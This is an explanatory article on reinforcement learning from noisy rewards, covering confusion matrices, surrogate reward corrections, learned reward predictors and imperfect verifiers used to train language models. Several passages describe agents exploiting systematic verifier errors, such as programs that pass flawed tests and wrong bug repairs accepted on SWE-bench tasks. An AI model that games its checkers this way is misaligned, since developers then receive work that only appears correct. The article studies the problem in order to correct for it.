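# Reinforcement learning from noisy rewards by estimating the noise

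## What a noisy reward is and how it can be modelled

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers set the reward, such as points in a game, the distance a robot walks or a mark for a correct answer. A sensor, a person or another program has to measure it, and all of these make mistakes, although textbook theory assumes that the agent receives the reward its designers meant. One family of methods treats the mistakes as random, estimates how often each true reward is recorded as a wrong one, and adjusts the rewards so that they are right on average.

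### A robot in a corridor

Take a robot in a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, with a charging dock in C. The room the robot is in is its *state*. In each state it picks an *action*, left or right (left in A just bumps the wall). Every action leads to a next state and a reward: 1 for reaching the dock, which ends the episode, and 0 for any other move. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of its rewards, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

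return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the dock has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it starts in A and 1 if it starts in B.

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, finds such a policy without a map of the corridor. It keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm updates one entry:

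Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here b runs over the actions available in s′, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and every entry starts at 0, the first arrival at the dock raises Q(B, right) to 0.5. On the next trip, the move from A to B raises Q(A, right) to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the second arrival raises Q(B, right) to 0.75. Further trips move Q(A, right) towards 0.9 and Q(B, right) towards 1. The table converges to the correct returns if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks so that its values sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

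In the update, only r carries information about the designers' goal. A wrong r distorts Q(B, right) directly, and the maximum then passes the error back to Q(A, right) and to the values of every earlier state.

### Three ways for the sensor to be wrong

Now suppose the robot detects its arrival with a light sensor that responds to a lamp on the dock. The *true reward* is 1 if the robot has docked and 0 otherwise. The *observed reward* is the sensor's reading. The agent learns from the observed reward alone, while its designers care about the true one. The episode ends only when the robot docks, whatever the sensor reads.

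The mildest fault is zero-mean noise, where each reading equals the true reward plus a random amount that averages zero. If that amount has a standard deviation of 0.3, a reading may be 1.4 on one arrival and 0.7 on the next, but the mean over 100 arrivals is typically within about 0.03 of the truth. Averaging enough readings removes the noise in principle, but a Q-learner with a constant α, the usual choice in practice, always gives weight to its latest few readings, so its estimates keep fluctuating.

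Random misreporting is worse, because it can shift the average. Suppose the sensor misses 20% of real arrivals and reads 1 on 10% of all other moves. The average reading is then 0.8 at the dock and 0.1 elsewhere, and more readings would not bring either average closer to the true reward. The best policy for the observed reward is never to dock, even though the average reading is eight times as high at the dock as elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, a robot that shuttles between A and B forever expects an observed return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.0, while a robot in B that docks at once expects 0.8.

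A systematic error recurs whenever some property of the situation recurs. Suppose sunlight through a window in A sets off the sensor, so that every move ending in A reads 1. Taking more readings doesn't help, because they all contain the same error. A robot that keeps bumping the wall in A collects an observed return of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with at most 1 for docking. The overall error rate can also understate this danger. In a corridor of 100 rooms with one such window, a robot that visited the rooms equally often would get a false reading on about 1% of its moves. Once it learned that moves ending in the room with the window read 1, it could spend nearly all its time there, and the measured error rate would climb towards 100% even though the sensor had not changed.

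In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models, Gupta and Joshi (2026) classify errors mainly by whether they are random or systematic. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on the true reward, and *systematic* if it also depends on some other property of what the agent did. An agent can learn to trigger or avoid only systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the agent can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, as in the sunlit room example.

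### The confusion matrix

For random misreporting, the standard description is the *confusion matrix*, which Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought to this problem. Let the reward take M possible levels, R₀ to R₍M₋₁₎. The entry in row j and column k is the probability that the agent observes level k when the true level is j:

c(j, k) = P(observed reward = Rₖ | true reward = Rⱼ)

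Each row sums to 1, which leaves M(M − 1) numbers to find. For the sensor that misses 20% of arrivals and gives 10% false alarms, the matrix is:

| | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True reward 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With two levels, two numbers fix everything. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly bad outcomes that earn a reward, here 0.1. The *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of truly good outcomes that earn none, here 0.2. From them comes a third quantity,

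J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

which is 0.7 for this sensor. J is also the determinant of the matrix, since (1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) − FPR × FNR reduces to 1 − FPR − FNR. Its meaning is easiest to see from the average observed reward:

average observed reward = FPR + J × true reward

So J is the average reading for a good outcome minus the average reading for a bad one, which is the signal that remains despite the errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) identifies J with Youden's index, a measure from 1950. J is 1 for a perfect sensor, 0 for one whose readings are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

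J alone doesn't determine what the robot learns, though. A sensor with no false positives and an FNR of 0.3 also has J = 0.7. With that sensor, shuttling between A and B earns nothing and docking earns 0.7 on average, so the robot learns to dock. The split between false positives and false negatives matters in any task where the agent can choose how long to keep collecting rewards.

The matrix also doesn't account for the state. Wang and colleagues first write the error process as a function of state and reward, then consider only errors that don't depend on the state. Some restriction is necessary, since earlier theory had shown that arbitrary errors can mislead any agent. But this restriction excludes the sunlit room. If half of the robot's undocked moves end in A and half in B, the sunlight gives an overall FPR of 0.5, although the rate is 1 in A and 0 in B.

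The original papers use conflicting notation for the error rates. Much of the mathematics comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which deals with mislabelled training data and uses a plus sign to mark the rate at which truly positive cases are labelled negative. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a plus sign on the same Greek letter marks the false positive rate, so copying a formula from one paper to the other without changing the signs swaps the two error rates.

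| | FPR | FNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natarajan and colleagues | ρ₋₁ | ρ₊₁ |
| Wang and colleagues | e₋ | e₊ |
| Rad and colleagues | δ_FP | δ_FN |
| Gupta and Joshi | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ |

### From walking robots to corrected rewards

Noisy rewards were a problem for real robots early on. In the 1997 technical report *Estimator Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, Pendrith and Ryan describe training a cheap six-legged robot to walk. Its main motion sensor was a computer mouse dragged behind it. Forward motion earned a positive reward, and backward or sideways motion a negative one. Because this signal was very noisy, they raised the step size α when successive errors in an estimate had the same sign and lowered it when they did not, which made learning visibly steadier. They also report that the signal's quality varied markedly with the surface under the robot, so even this early case does not fit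 a model in which the noise is independent of the state.

Moreno, Martín and colleagues, in *Noisy reinforcements in Reinforcement Learning* (2006), tested noisy rewards in gridworlds, small mazes of squares in which the agent earns 1 at the goal and −1 for leaving the grid. They added zero-mean Gaussian noise to the rewards and tested 18 combinations of noise level, grid size and the presence of walls. Plain Q-learning found a correct policy in every run for only 3 combinations. Replacing each reward with a moving average of recent rewards for the same state raised that number to 16. The moving average worked less well against occasional sharp pulses of noise, and on the largest grid learning stalled in 14 of 16 combinations.

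Averaging of this kind doesn't help when the average itself is wrong. The remedy came from supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. In 1988 Angluin and Laird proposed a model in which every label flips with the same fixed probability, below one half. Natarajan and colleagues let the probability differ between the two classes and showed how to correct for the flips without knowing which labels are wrong. A learning program normally receives a penalty, called the loss, for each prediction that disagrees with a label. They replaced this loss with a weighted combination of the losses under both possible labels, and chose the weights from the two error rates so that its average over random flips equals the loss on the true label. On one synthetic dataset their methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

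Noise is harder to handle in rewards than in the labels of a fixed dataset, because an error in a reward spreads through later value estimates and changes what the agent does next, and so which rewards it receives. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict the reward and then trained the agent on the predictions, which is a more powerful form of averaging. Wang, Liu and Li, in a paper first circulated the same year, applied the label-noise correction to rewards and added a way to estimate the confusion matrix during training. The corrected reward, whose average equals the true reward, is called a *surrogate reward*.

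### Verifiers and language models

The idea returned in 2025 and 2026 because developers changed how they train language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers a question, and a *verifier*, which is a program or another model, gives the answer a reward of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The language model is the policy, the question is the state, and the whole answer is one action. Usually the model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its *group-relative advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Some methods also divide by the group's standard deviation. The approach got its name from a training recipe called Tülu 3 and became popular through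 the model DeepSeek-R1.

For mathematics, the verifier typically extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. If the reference is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a checker that compares the text character by character may reject a correct answer, which is a false negative. Such errors are common. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based verifier had marked wrong, and counted an answer as correct only if two other language models both accepted it. By that test, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. When they checked 200 of these by hand, they found one mistake. The most common causes of the false negatives were differences in language, formatting and notation.

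That 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, whereas the FNR, which correction formulas need, is a share of the correct answers. Suppose a verifier rejects 200 answers, of which 77 (38.5%) are correct. If it also accepts 800 correct answers, the FNR is 77/877, or 8.8%. If it accepts only 100 correct answers, the FNR is 77/177, or 43.5%.

Programming tasks tend to produce the opposite error, a false positive. The verifier runs the model's program on a set of tests. If a task asks for the largest number in a list, and every test list happens to be in ascending order, a program that returns the last number passes every test and earns a full reward. In one of the audits that Gupta and Joshi collect, an automated attacker looked for wrong repairs to software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the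 tests.

Researchers have also applied the two-level sensor model to verifiers that mark answers 1 or 0 and are sometimes mistaken. Rad and colleagues describe a verifier by its FPR and FNR and study how J affects training on programming tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does the same for agents that operate a computer, where a vision model judges whether the agent has completed its task. The sensor model fits verifiers imperfectly, because their errors can be systematic. A string-matching checker that rejects "0.5" will reject it every time, and a program that returns the last number will pass those ascending lists every time. A single FPR and FNR describe such errors only as averages over the current questions and the answers produced by the model being trained.

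## Averaging out noise with a learned reward model

A moving average of the reward for each square of a maze works because the agent keeps returning to the same squares. But a walking robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds that almost never repeats exactly. The neural network that Romoff and colleagues trained to predict rewards addresses this by combining noisy rewards from similar states.

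### How the prediction enters the learning

The method fits most easily into an *actor-critic* algorithm, in which the agent has two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s under the current policy. After a move from s to s′ with observed reward r, the agent computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The sum r + γV(s′) is called the target. If δ is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so the agent raises V(s) and makes that action more likely. If δ is negative, it does the opposite. A single reward reading that is too high by chance therefore distorts both the values and the policy.

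Romoff and colleagues add a third network, R̂, and train it on the same experience to minimise the average of (r − R̂)². They then put its output where the reward used to be:

δ = R̂ + γV(s′) − V(s)

The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. Squared error matters because the mean of a set of readings is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. If the sensor reads 1.4, 0.7 and 0.9 on three similar arrivals, the best single prediction is their mean, 1.0.

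A separate reward network can usefully average over older moves than the critic can, because the mean reward for a given action in a given state doesn't change with the policy. The critic also averages over many moves, but V(s) has to follow the policy as it changes, which limits how far back that averaging is useful.

The extra network can also make training diverge. This happened in some runs because R̂'s early predictions were bad, so Romoff and colleagues blended its output with the observed reward and phased out the observed reward over the first fifth of training.

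### Why the variance falls

The effect is easiest to calculate for a table that stores, for each state and action, the average of N independent readings. With a single reading, the variance of the target is

Var(r) + Var(γV(s′)) + 2 Cov(r, γV(s′))

The average of N readings has variance Var(r)/N. Only the latest of those readings belongs to the current move, so the covariance also shrinks by a factor of N. The target's variance becomes

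Var(r)/N + Var(γV(s′)) + (2/N) Cov(r, γV(s′))

and the reduction is

(1 − 1/N) × [Var(r) + 2 Cov(r, γV(s′))]

This can't be negative if the covariance is zero or positive. The covariance is zero when the sensor noise is unrelated to where the robot goes next. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a variance of 0.09, and the discounted value of the next state has a variance of 0.04. A target using one reading then has a variance of 0.13. Averaging nine readings reduces that to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and averaging 900 reduces it to 0.0401. Averaging rewards can't reduce the 0.04 that comes from the next state.

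If the covariance between the reward and the next state's value is strongly negative, averaging the reward increases the target's variance. For example, suppose an action half the time gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 0, and half the time gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a discounted value of 1. The target is always 1. If the agent replaces the reward with its average of 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 or 1.5, and its variance rises from 0 to 0.25. In general, averaging over many readings helps only if Var(r) is greater than −2 Cov(r, γV(s′)). Romoff and colleagues expect the covariance to be positive in most tasks.

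With zero-mean noise of standard deviation 0.3 and a constant step size of 0.5, the corridor robot's estimate of Q(B, right) under plain Q-learning keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.17, however long the robot trains. If the robot instead learns from the running average of its dock readings, the standard deviation is about 0.03 after 100 arrivals and still falling.

### What the network needs to see

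The network can predict the reward from the state alone, R(s); the state and action, R(s, a); or the state, action and next state, R(s, a, s′). Each extra input makes the regression harder, but if the network lacks an input that the reward depends on, it averages away real differences in reward along with the noise.

A reward model that takes only the state as input, R(s), fails badly on the simulated robot arm Reacher, where part of the reward is a penalty on the action itself. R(s) can't reproduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid heavily penalized actions. Even without noise, the agent trained with R(s) ended at an average return of −99.9, compared with −6.5 with R(s, a) and −43.1 for random actions. R(s) was enough in Atari games, where the reward usually arrives several steps after the action that earned it.

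### Results on simulated robots and games

The simplest test used a chain of five states in which the agent always moves right and collects rewards of 1, 2 or 5, each given only half the time. Over 100 episodes, averaged rewards gave more accurate value estimates than sampled ones, and the agent could use larger step sizes.

The main tests used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Reacher, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. The learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Romoff and colleagues trained for a million steps, repeated every setting with ten random seeds, and gave the reward network all three inputs. They compared it with plain PPO and with a PPO whose critic had to predict the reward as a side task but did not learn from the prediction.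 They measured the gain over the better of these two baselines as

gain = (return with R̂ − best baseline) / |best baseline − random policy|

They corrupted the rewards in three ways: adding Gaussian noise, replacing some rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, and replacing some with 0. The gains below are averages over the four tasks.

| Noise | Level | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, by standard deviation | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 29% / 74% / 90% / 176% |
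| Random replacement, by share of rewards | 10% / 20% / 30% / 40% | 84% / 98% / 184% / 557% |
| Replacement with 0, by share of rewards | 60% / 70% / 80% / 90% / 95% | 0% / −5% / 4% / 59% / 105% |

With no added noise, the reward network lowered performance on all four tasks, by 7.6% on average. Its predictions are never perfect, so they can only add error when the observed rewards are already correct.

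The 557% is misleading, because HalfCheetah alone contributes 511 of those percentage points. The raw returns at 40% random replacement show why:

| Task | Random policy | Best baseline | With R̂ | Best baseline, no noise | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 17 | 759 | 1,578 | 1,992 | 110% |
| Walker2d | 2 | 321 | 431 | 2,672 | 35% |
| Reacher | −43.1 | −37.8 | −35.7 | −6.4 | 40% |
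| HalfCheetah | −272 | −305 | 368 | 1,463 | 2,044% |

On HalfCheetah, the best baseline finished slightly below a random policy, so the formula divides the improvement by a gap of only 33 points. The other three tasks average 62%. R̂ did improve on the baseline on HalfCheetah, but it recovered only a little over a third of what noise-free training gains over random actions. It recovered most of the loss on Hopper and very little on Walker2d and Reacher.

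*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) later replicated the method on the same four tasks, with less favourable results. It used a different implementation of PPO, twice as many training steps and 20 seeds. With 40% random replacement on HalfCheetah, plain PPO reached 2,928 and the reward network 2,825. The difference is well within the standard errors, which were more than 200. In the 2018 experiments, plain PPO had ended at −432 in the same setting, so much of the original gain probably came from a baseline that was unusually fragile under noise.

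When Chen and colleagues drew the replacements from each task's full range of rewards, the method helped on HalfCheetah (2,219 against 1,511 at 40%) but hurt on Reacher (−55.8 against −44.5). They suggest that having to learn the reward sometimes hurts more than the lower variance helps.

Romoff and colleagues also tested the reward network on Atari games, using the actor-critic algorithm A2C and three seeds. The average gain rose from 13% with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to 633% at 0.4, but without noise there was a 9% loss. Some of these percentages again have small denominators. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a gain of 1,883% means an improvement from −20.4 to −15.1. Breakout is much better evidence. At the highest noise level, the reward network averaged 210 points and the best baseline 11. The network's score was not far below the 275 that the best baseline reached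 without noise.

### Later uses

Agents that train inside a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, need a reward predictor. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the policy practises on imagined sequences, and a learned reward predictor supplies all the rewards. The predictor's main purpose is to let the policy practise without the real environment, but its output format is also meant to handle random rewards of very different sizes.

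Teams of agents need a modified version, because the same action in the same state can earn different rewards depending on what the other agents do. *Distributional Reward Estimation for Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that predicting a single reward value worked less well as the number of agents and the noise increased. Their network predicts the mean and spread of the reward for every action the agent could have taken. Training combines the reward received with sampled rewards for the other actions, each weighted by the policy's probability of choosing that action. Chen and colleagues also predict a distribution of rewards, but for a single agent.

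### Averaging leaves the bias in place

With more data, R̂ approaches the mean of the *observed* reward. Its expected squared distance from the true reward is

Var(r)/N + bias²

where the bias is the difference between the mean observed reward and the true reward. Take the corridor sensor that gives false alarms on 10% of the moves that don't reach the dock. The readings for those moves have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and a bias of 0.1. After nine readings the expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.01. After 900 it is 0.0001 + 0.01. The robot ends up with very precise estimates of the wrong rewards, and it still learns never to dock.

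Romoff and colleagues' own measurements show the same effect. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the observed rewards had a mean squared error of 0.16 in all four MuJoCo tasks, and the network reduced it to between 0.006 and 0.028. When 95% of rewards were replaced with 0, the network's error matched that of the observed rewards to three decimal places in every task. The mean observed reward is then only 5% of the true reward, so a network that predicts this mean perfectly still underestimates the true reward by 95%.

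That bias is harmless because multiplying every reward by 0.05 doesn't change which policy is best. Random replacement is harmless for the same reason, since it multiplies the mean reward by the share of rewards left intact. The Gaussian noise has a mean of zero, so it adds no bias. None of the 2018 experiments therefore tested a bias that could mislead the agent. Chen and colleagues describe the method as assuming that noise leaves the best policy unchanged, and give as an example a mean observed reward equal to a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. But when the agent controls the length of an episode, noise of that form can change the best policy. The corridor sensor meets this condition, yet it makes avoiding the dock the best policy.

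The same limit applies to language models that grade answers, where developers often average several verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that averaging K evaluations divides the variance by K and leaves the bias unchanged. Going from one evaluation to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with diminishing returns because the grader tended to repeat its mistakes on harder examples. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), a phone-operating agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4% when its developers had a model judge each attempt five times. They also replaced the judge's single overall verdict with a checklist, so the repetition may account for only part of the gain.

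Adding a different judge doesn't necessarily help either, because the average then includes both judges' biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions, using other models to score its answers. It reached 0.296 on a health benchmark when trained with one judge, 0.338 with another and 0.307 with the average of the two. The score rose to 0.347 when they also neutralised the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, by giving each of them the average reward of its group.

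Comparing two judges can't reveal an error they both make. Surrogate rewards correct the average reward if the errors are random, and Wang and colleagues note that combining them with reward prediction can reduce the remaining variance.

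## Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

Some error rates are known because people add the errors on purpose. In randomised response, a survey method from 1965, people facing a sensitive question flip a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully. The researcher can't tell which answers are false but knows how likely a false answer is. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) applies the idea to recommender systems, where random flips hide each user's true reaction from the system. When the rates are known, simple algebra removes the bias that remains after averaging.

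### Two reward levels

Let x₀ be the surrogate reward for a reading of 0 and x₁ the surrogate for a reading of 1. Wang and colleagues choose them so that the average surrogate equals the true reward, whichever level the true reward has. A good outcome reads 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a bad outcome reads 1 with probability FPR, so the requirement is a pair of equations:

(1 − FNR) x₁ + FNR x₀ = 1

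FPR x₁ + (1 − FPR) x₀ = 0

Subtracting the second from the first leaves J(x₁ − x₀) = 1, so the two surrogates must lie 1/J apart. Putting x₁ = x₀ + 1/J into the second equation then gives

x₀ = −FPR / J and x₁ = (1 − FPR) / J

Both are cases of one formula:

surrogate reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

The subtraction removes the average reward that bad outcomes receive by mistake, and the division restores the difference in average reward between good and bad outcomes to its full size. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses the same formula to train language models.

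For the corridor sensor, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7. A reading of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143, and a reading of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286. Both averages check:

- docking: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
- any other move: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

Shuttling between A and B was worth 1.0 with the raw readings, more than the 0.8 for docking from B. The surrogate rewards lower the value of shuttling to 0 and raise that of docking to 1, as the designers intended.

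The two surrogates necessarily lie outside the original range of 0 to 1. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, and clipping the surrogates to between 0 and 1 would turn them back into the raw readings.

For any two reward levels, a low r₋ and a high r₊, the same steps give

surrogate for a reading of r₊ = [(1 − FPR) r₊ − FNR r₋] / J

surrogate for a reading of r₋ = [(1 − FNR) r₋ − FPR r₊] / J

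Natarajan and colleagues use a label correction of the same form and assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1, which makes J positive. The algebra also works when J is negative. If a sensor gives the wrong reading 70% of the time for both outcomes, J is −0.4, and the correction changes a reading of 1 to −0.75 and a reading of 0 to 1.75. The correction fails only when J = 0, because good and bad outcomes then produce the same mix of readings.

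### More than two levels

With M levels there are M surrogates to find, R̂₀ to R̂₍M₋₁₎, and one equation for each true level j:

c(j, 0) R̂₀ + c(j, 1) R̂₁ + … + c(j, M−1) R̂₍M₋₁₎ = Rⱼ

In matrix form this is CR̂ = R, where C is the confusion matrix and R the column of true levels. If C has an inverse, the solution is

R̂ = C⁻¹R

Suppose the true levels are 0, 1 and 2, and the only fault is that the sensor reads level 2 as 0 in 60% of cases:

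| | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Average reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True reward 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The first two equations give R̂₀ = 0 and R̂₁ = 1. The third is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × R̂₂ = 2, so a reading of 2 must count as 5. Without the correction, the average reward is 0.8 for the best outcome and 1 for the middling one. An agent choosing between them will settle on the middling one, and more data will only make it more certain. Chen and colleagues say they based their own noise model on a confusion matrix partly because it can represent noise that changes the best policy.

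Having more reward levels doesn't always scramble their order. If a sensor with M levels is wrong with probability σ and all the wrong levels are equally likely, the average reading is a linear function of the true reward, with slope 1 − σM/(M − 1). For three levels the slope is 1 − 1.5σ, so the order is preserved until σ reaches two thirds, where the slope is zero. The order in the table is scrambled because errors affect one level much more than its neighbour.

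An exact correction is always possible when the matrix of error rates has an inverse, and sometimes possible when it doesn't. For example, if a sensor always reads levels 0 and 2 correctly but reads level 1 as 0 half the time and as 2 the other half, the matrix has no inverse because the sensor never reads 1. But the raw readings for each level already average to its true value, so they need no correction.

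There can also be more kinds of reading than levels of reward. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) covers this general case for label noise and shows that an exact correction exists whenever some linear map undoes the matrix. For example, a sensor for rewards of 0 and 1 might never be wrong but return nothing 20% of the time. One exact correction counts a missing reading or a reading of 0 as 0, and a reading of 1 as 1.25. Another counts a missing reading as 0.5, a reading of 1 as 1.125 and a reading of 0 as −0.125. Both are right on average. The second has less variance when the true reward is 1 (0.0625 instead of 0.25), but only the first has no variance when the true reward is 0.

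### When the correction changes the best policy

For any two reward levels, the straight-line formula for the average reading becomes:

average observed reward = J × true reward + (FPR × r₊ + FNR × r₋)

As long as J is positive, only the constant in brackets, which the agent collects on every step, can change the best policy.

In a *continuing* task, one that never ends, every policy collects this constant forever. The average observed return is J times the true return plus constant/(1 − γ). The last term is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, prove this for any rewards that are multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Given enough data, an agent in a continuing task would therefore learn the same policy with or without the correction.

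This holds even if the two error rates are very different, but the same is not true of noisy labels. Natarajan and colleagues show that when the two classes have different flip rates, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy labels can differ from the one that makes the fewest on the true labels. Correcting for label noise can therefore change which classifier is chosen, even in cases where the equivalent correction to rewards would only shift and rescale them.

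Where episodes can end, a policy whose episodes last T steps collects the constant T times, which adds constant × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to its return. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, which is why the corridor robot avoids the dock, and a negative constant favours short ones. Wang and colleagues test their method on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. The true reward is +1 for every step until the pole tips too far, the cart strays or the episode reaches its step limit. The noise turns some of these rewards into −1. If it flips 70% of them, the average reading is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, and the policy with the highest observed return drops the pole as soon as possible. This happens even though J is positive, at 0.3 (the FPR is 0 because there are no true rewards of −1 to misread). The surrogates are 1.7/0.3 = 5.67 for a reading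 of +1 and −1 for a reading of −1. They average 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 = 1, so each further step again adds to the expected return. The raw average turns negative only when more than half the readings flip, so below that point the best policy in CartPole stays the same even without correction.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, explain that the end of an episode is equivalent to a state in which the agent stays forever and earns 0. Adding a constant b to every reward before the end, but not to those zeros, changes how ending compares with carrying on. To preserve the ranking, the last reward must change by b/(1 − γ), the discounted total of b on that step and every step after it. In the corridor, the false alarms add 0.1 to every average reward, including the one for docking. The last reward must rise by 0.1/(1 − 0.9)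 = 1.0 in total, so the designers could also repair the ranking by leaving the readings as they are and giving the robot an extra reward of 0.9 when it docks. Docking from B would then be worth 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 on average, against 1.0 for shuttling.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) shows that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, the only change that is safe in every task is adding the difference between some function's values at successive states. Adding a constant to every reward fits this rule when combined with the extra reward at the end of the episode, using a function that equals 0 once the episode is over. If all episodes have the same length, the constant is safe without the extra reward. This includes the case where a language model's answer is treated as a single action, since every episode then has length one.

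Wang, Guo and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need the error rates. Their *peer reward* is the observed reward minus another observed reward drawn at random from all states and actions. The error constant appears in both terms and cancels, so the average is J × (true reward − average true reward of the random draws). They prove that Q-learning with this reward finds the best policy, but the proof relates the peer reward to the true one by summing rewards over an infinite future. That step doesn't hold when the length of an episode depends on the policy. In CartPole every true reward is +1, so the average peer reward is J × (1 − 1) = 0, and keeping the pole up earns no more on average than dropping it. In their CartPole tests they avoided this by subtracting only a fifth of the random draw, and they kept the error rates at 0.4 or below, where the average observed reward is still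 positive.

### The price in variance and data

The surrogate is right on average but varies more than the true reward. Its variance has two parts:

Var(surrogate) = Var(true reward) + average of Var(surrogate | true reward)

The second part can't be negative, so the surrogate's variance is at least as large as the true reward's. With rewards of 0 and 1, the second part is FNR(1 − FNR)/J² for good outcomes and FPR(1 − FPR)/J² for bad ones. The corridor sensor's surrogates have variances of 0.33 and 0.18, about twice the variances of its raw readings.

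As J approaches 0, the surrogates grow without limit. The last column of this table shows how many readings of a good outcome it takes to estimate its reward with a standard error of 0.1.

| FPR | FNR | J | Surrogate for 0 | Surrogate for 1 | Readings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.14 | 1.29 | 33 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 131 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 600 |
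| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 2,475 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | −24.5 | 25.5 | 62,475 |

Errors in the assumed rates do much more harm when J is small. Suppose the designers of the sensor with both rates at 0.45 believe its FPR is 0.43. They compute J as 0.12, and each bad outcome still gets an average surrogate reward of 0.02/0.12 = 0.17. At γ = 0.9, shuttling is worth 1.67 and docking 1, so the robot avoids the dock again. With the original sensor, the same 0.02 error (an assumed FPR of 0.08 instead of 0.10) makes shuttling worth only 0.28.

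For M levels and true rewards between 0 and Rₘₐₓ, Wang and colleagues prove that

Var(true reward) ≤ Var(surrogate) ≤ M² Rₘₐₓ² / det(C)²

The upper limit comes from the standard formula for an inverse matrix, in which each entry is a smaller determinant divided by det(C). Because each row of C sums to 1, these smaller determinants have absolute value at most 1, so the absolute value of a surrogate is at most M Rₘₐₓ/|det(C)|.

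With many levels, this limit can be far above the actual variance. For example, suppose a 17-level sensor is wrong 47% of the time, with all wrong levels equally likely. The average reading then changes by only half as much as the true reward, so the correction doubles the spacing between the levels, and the surrogate's variance can't exceed Rₘₐₓ². But det(C) is 0.5 to the 16th power, so the formula gives a limit of about 10¹² Rₘₐₓ². A tiny determinant therefore doesn't prove that correction is hopeless when there are more than two levels.

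The second result of Wang and colleagues concerns the amount of data. It assumes a simulator that the agent can query for any action in any state, and a version of Q-learning that works in T phases, with the same number of queries for every state and action in each phase. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy comes within ε of the best possible return from every state after a number of queries of order

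|S||A|T / (ε² (1 − γ)² det(C)²) × log(|S||A|T / δ)

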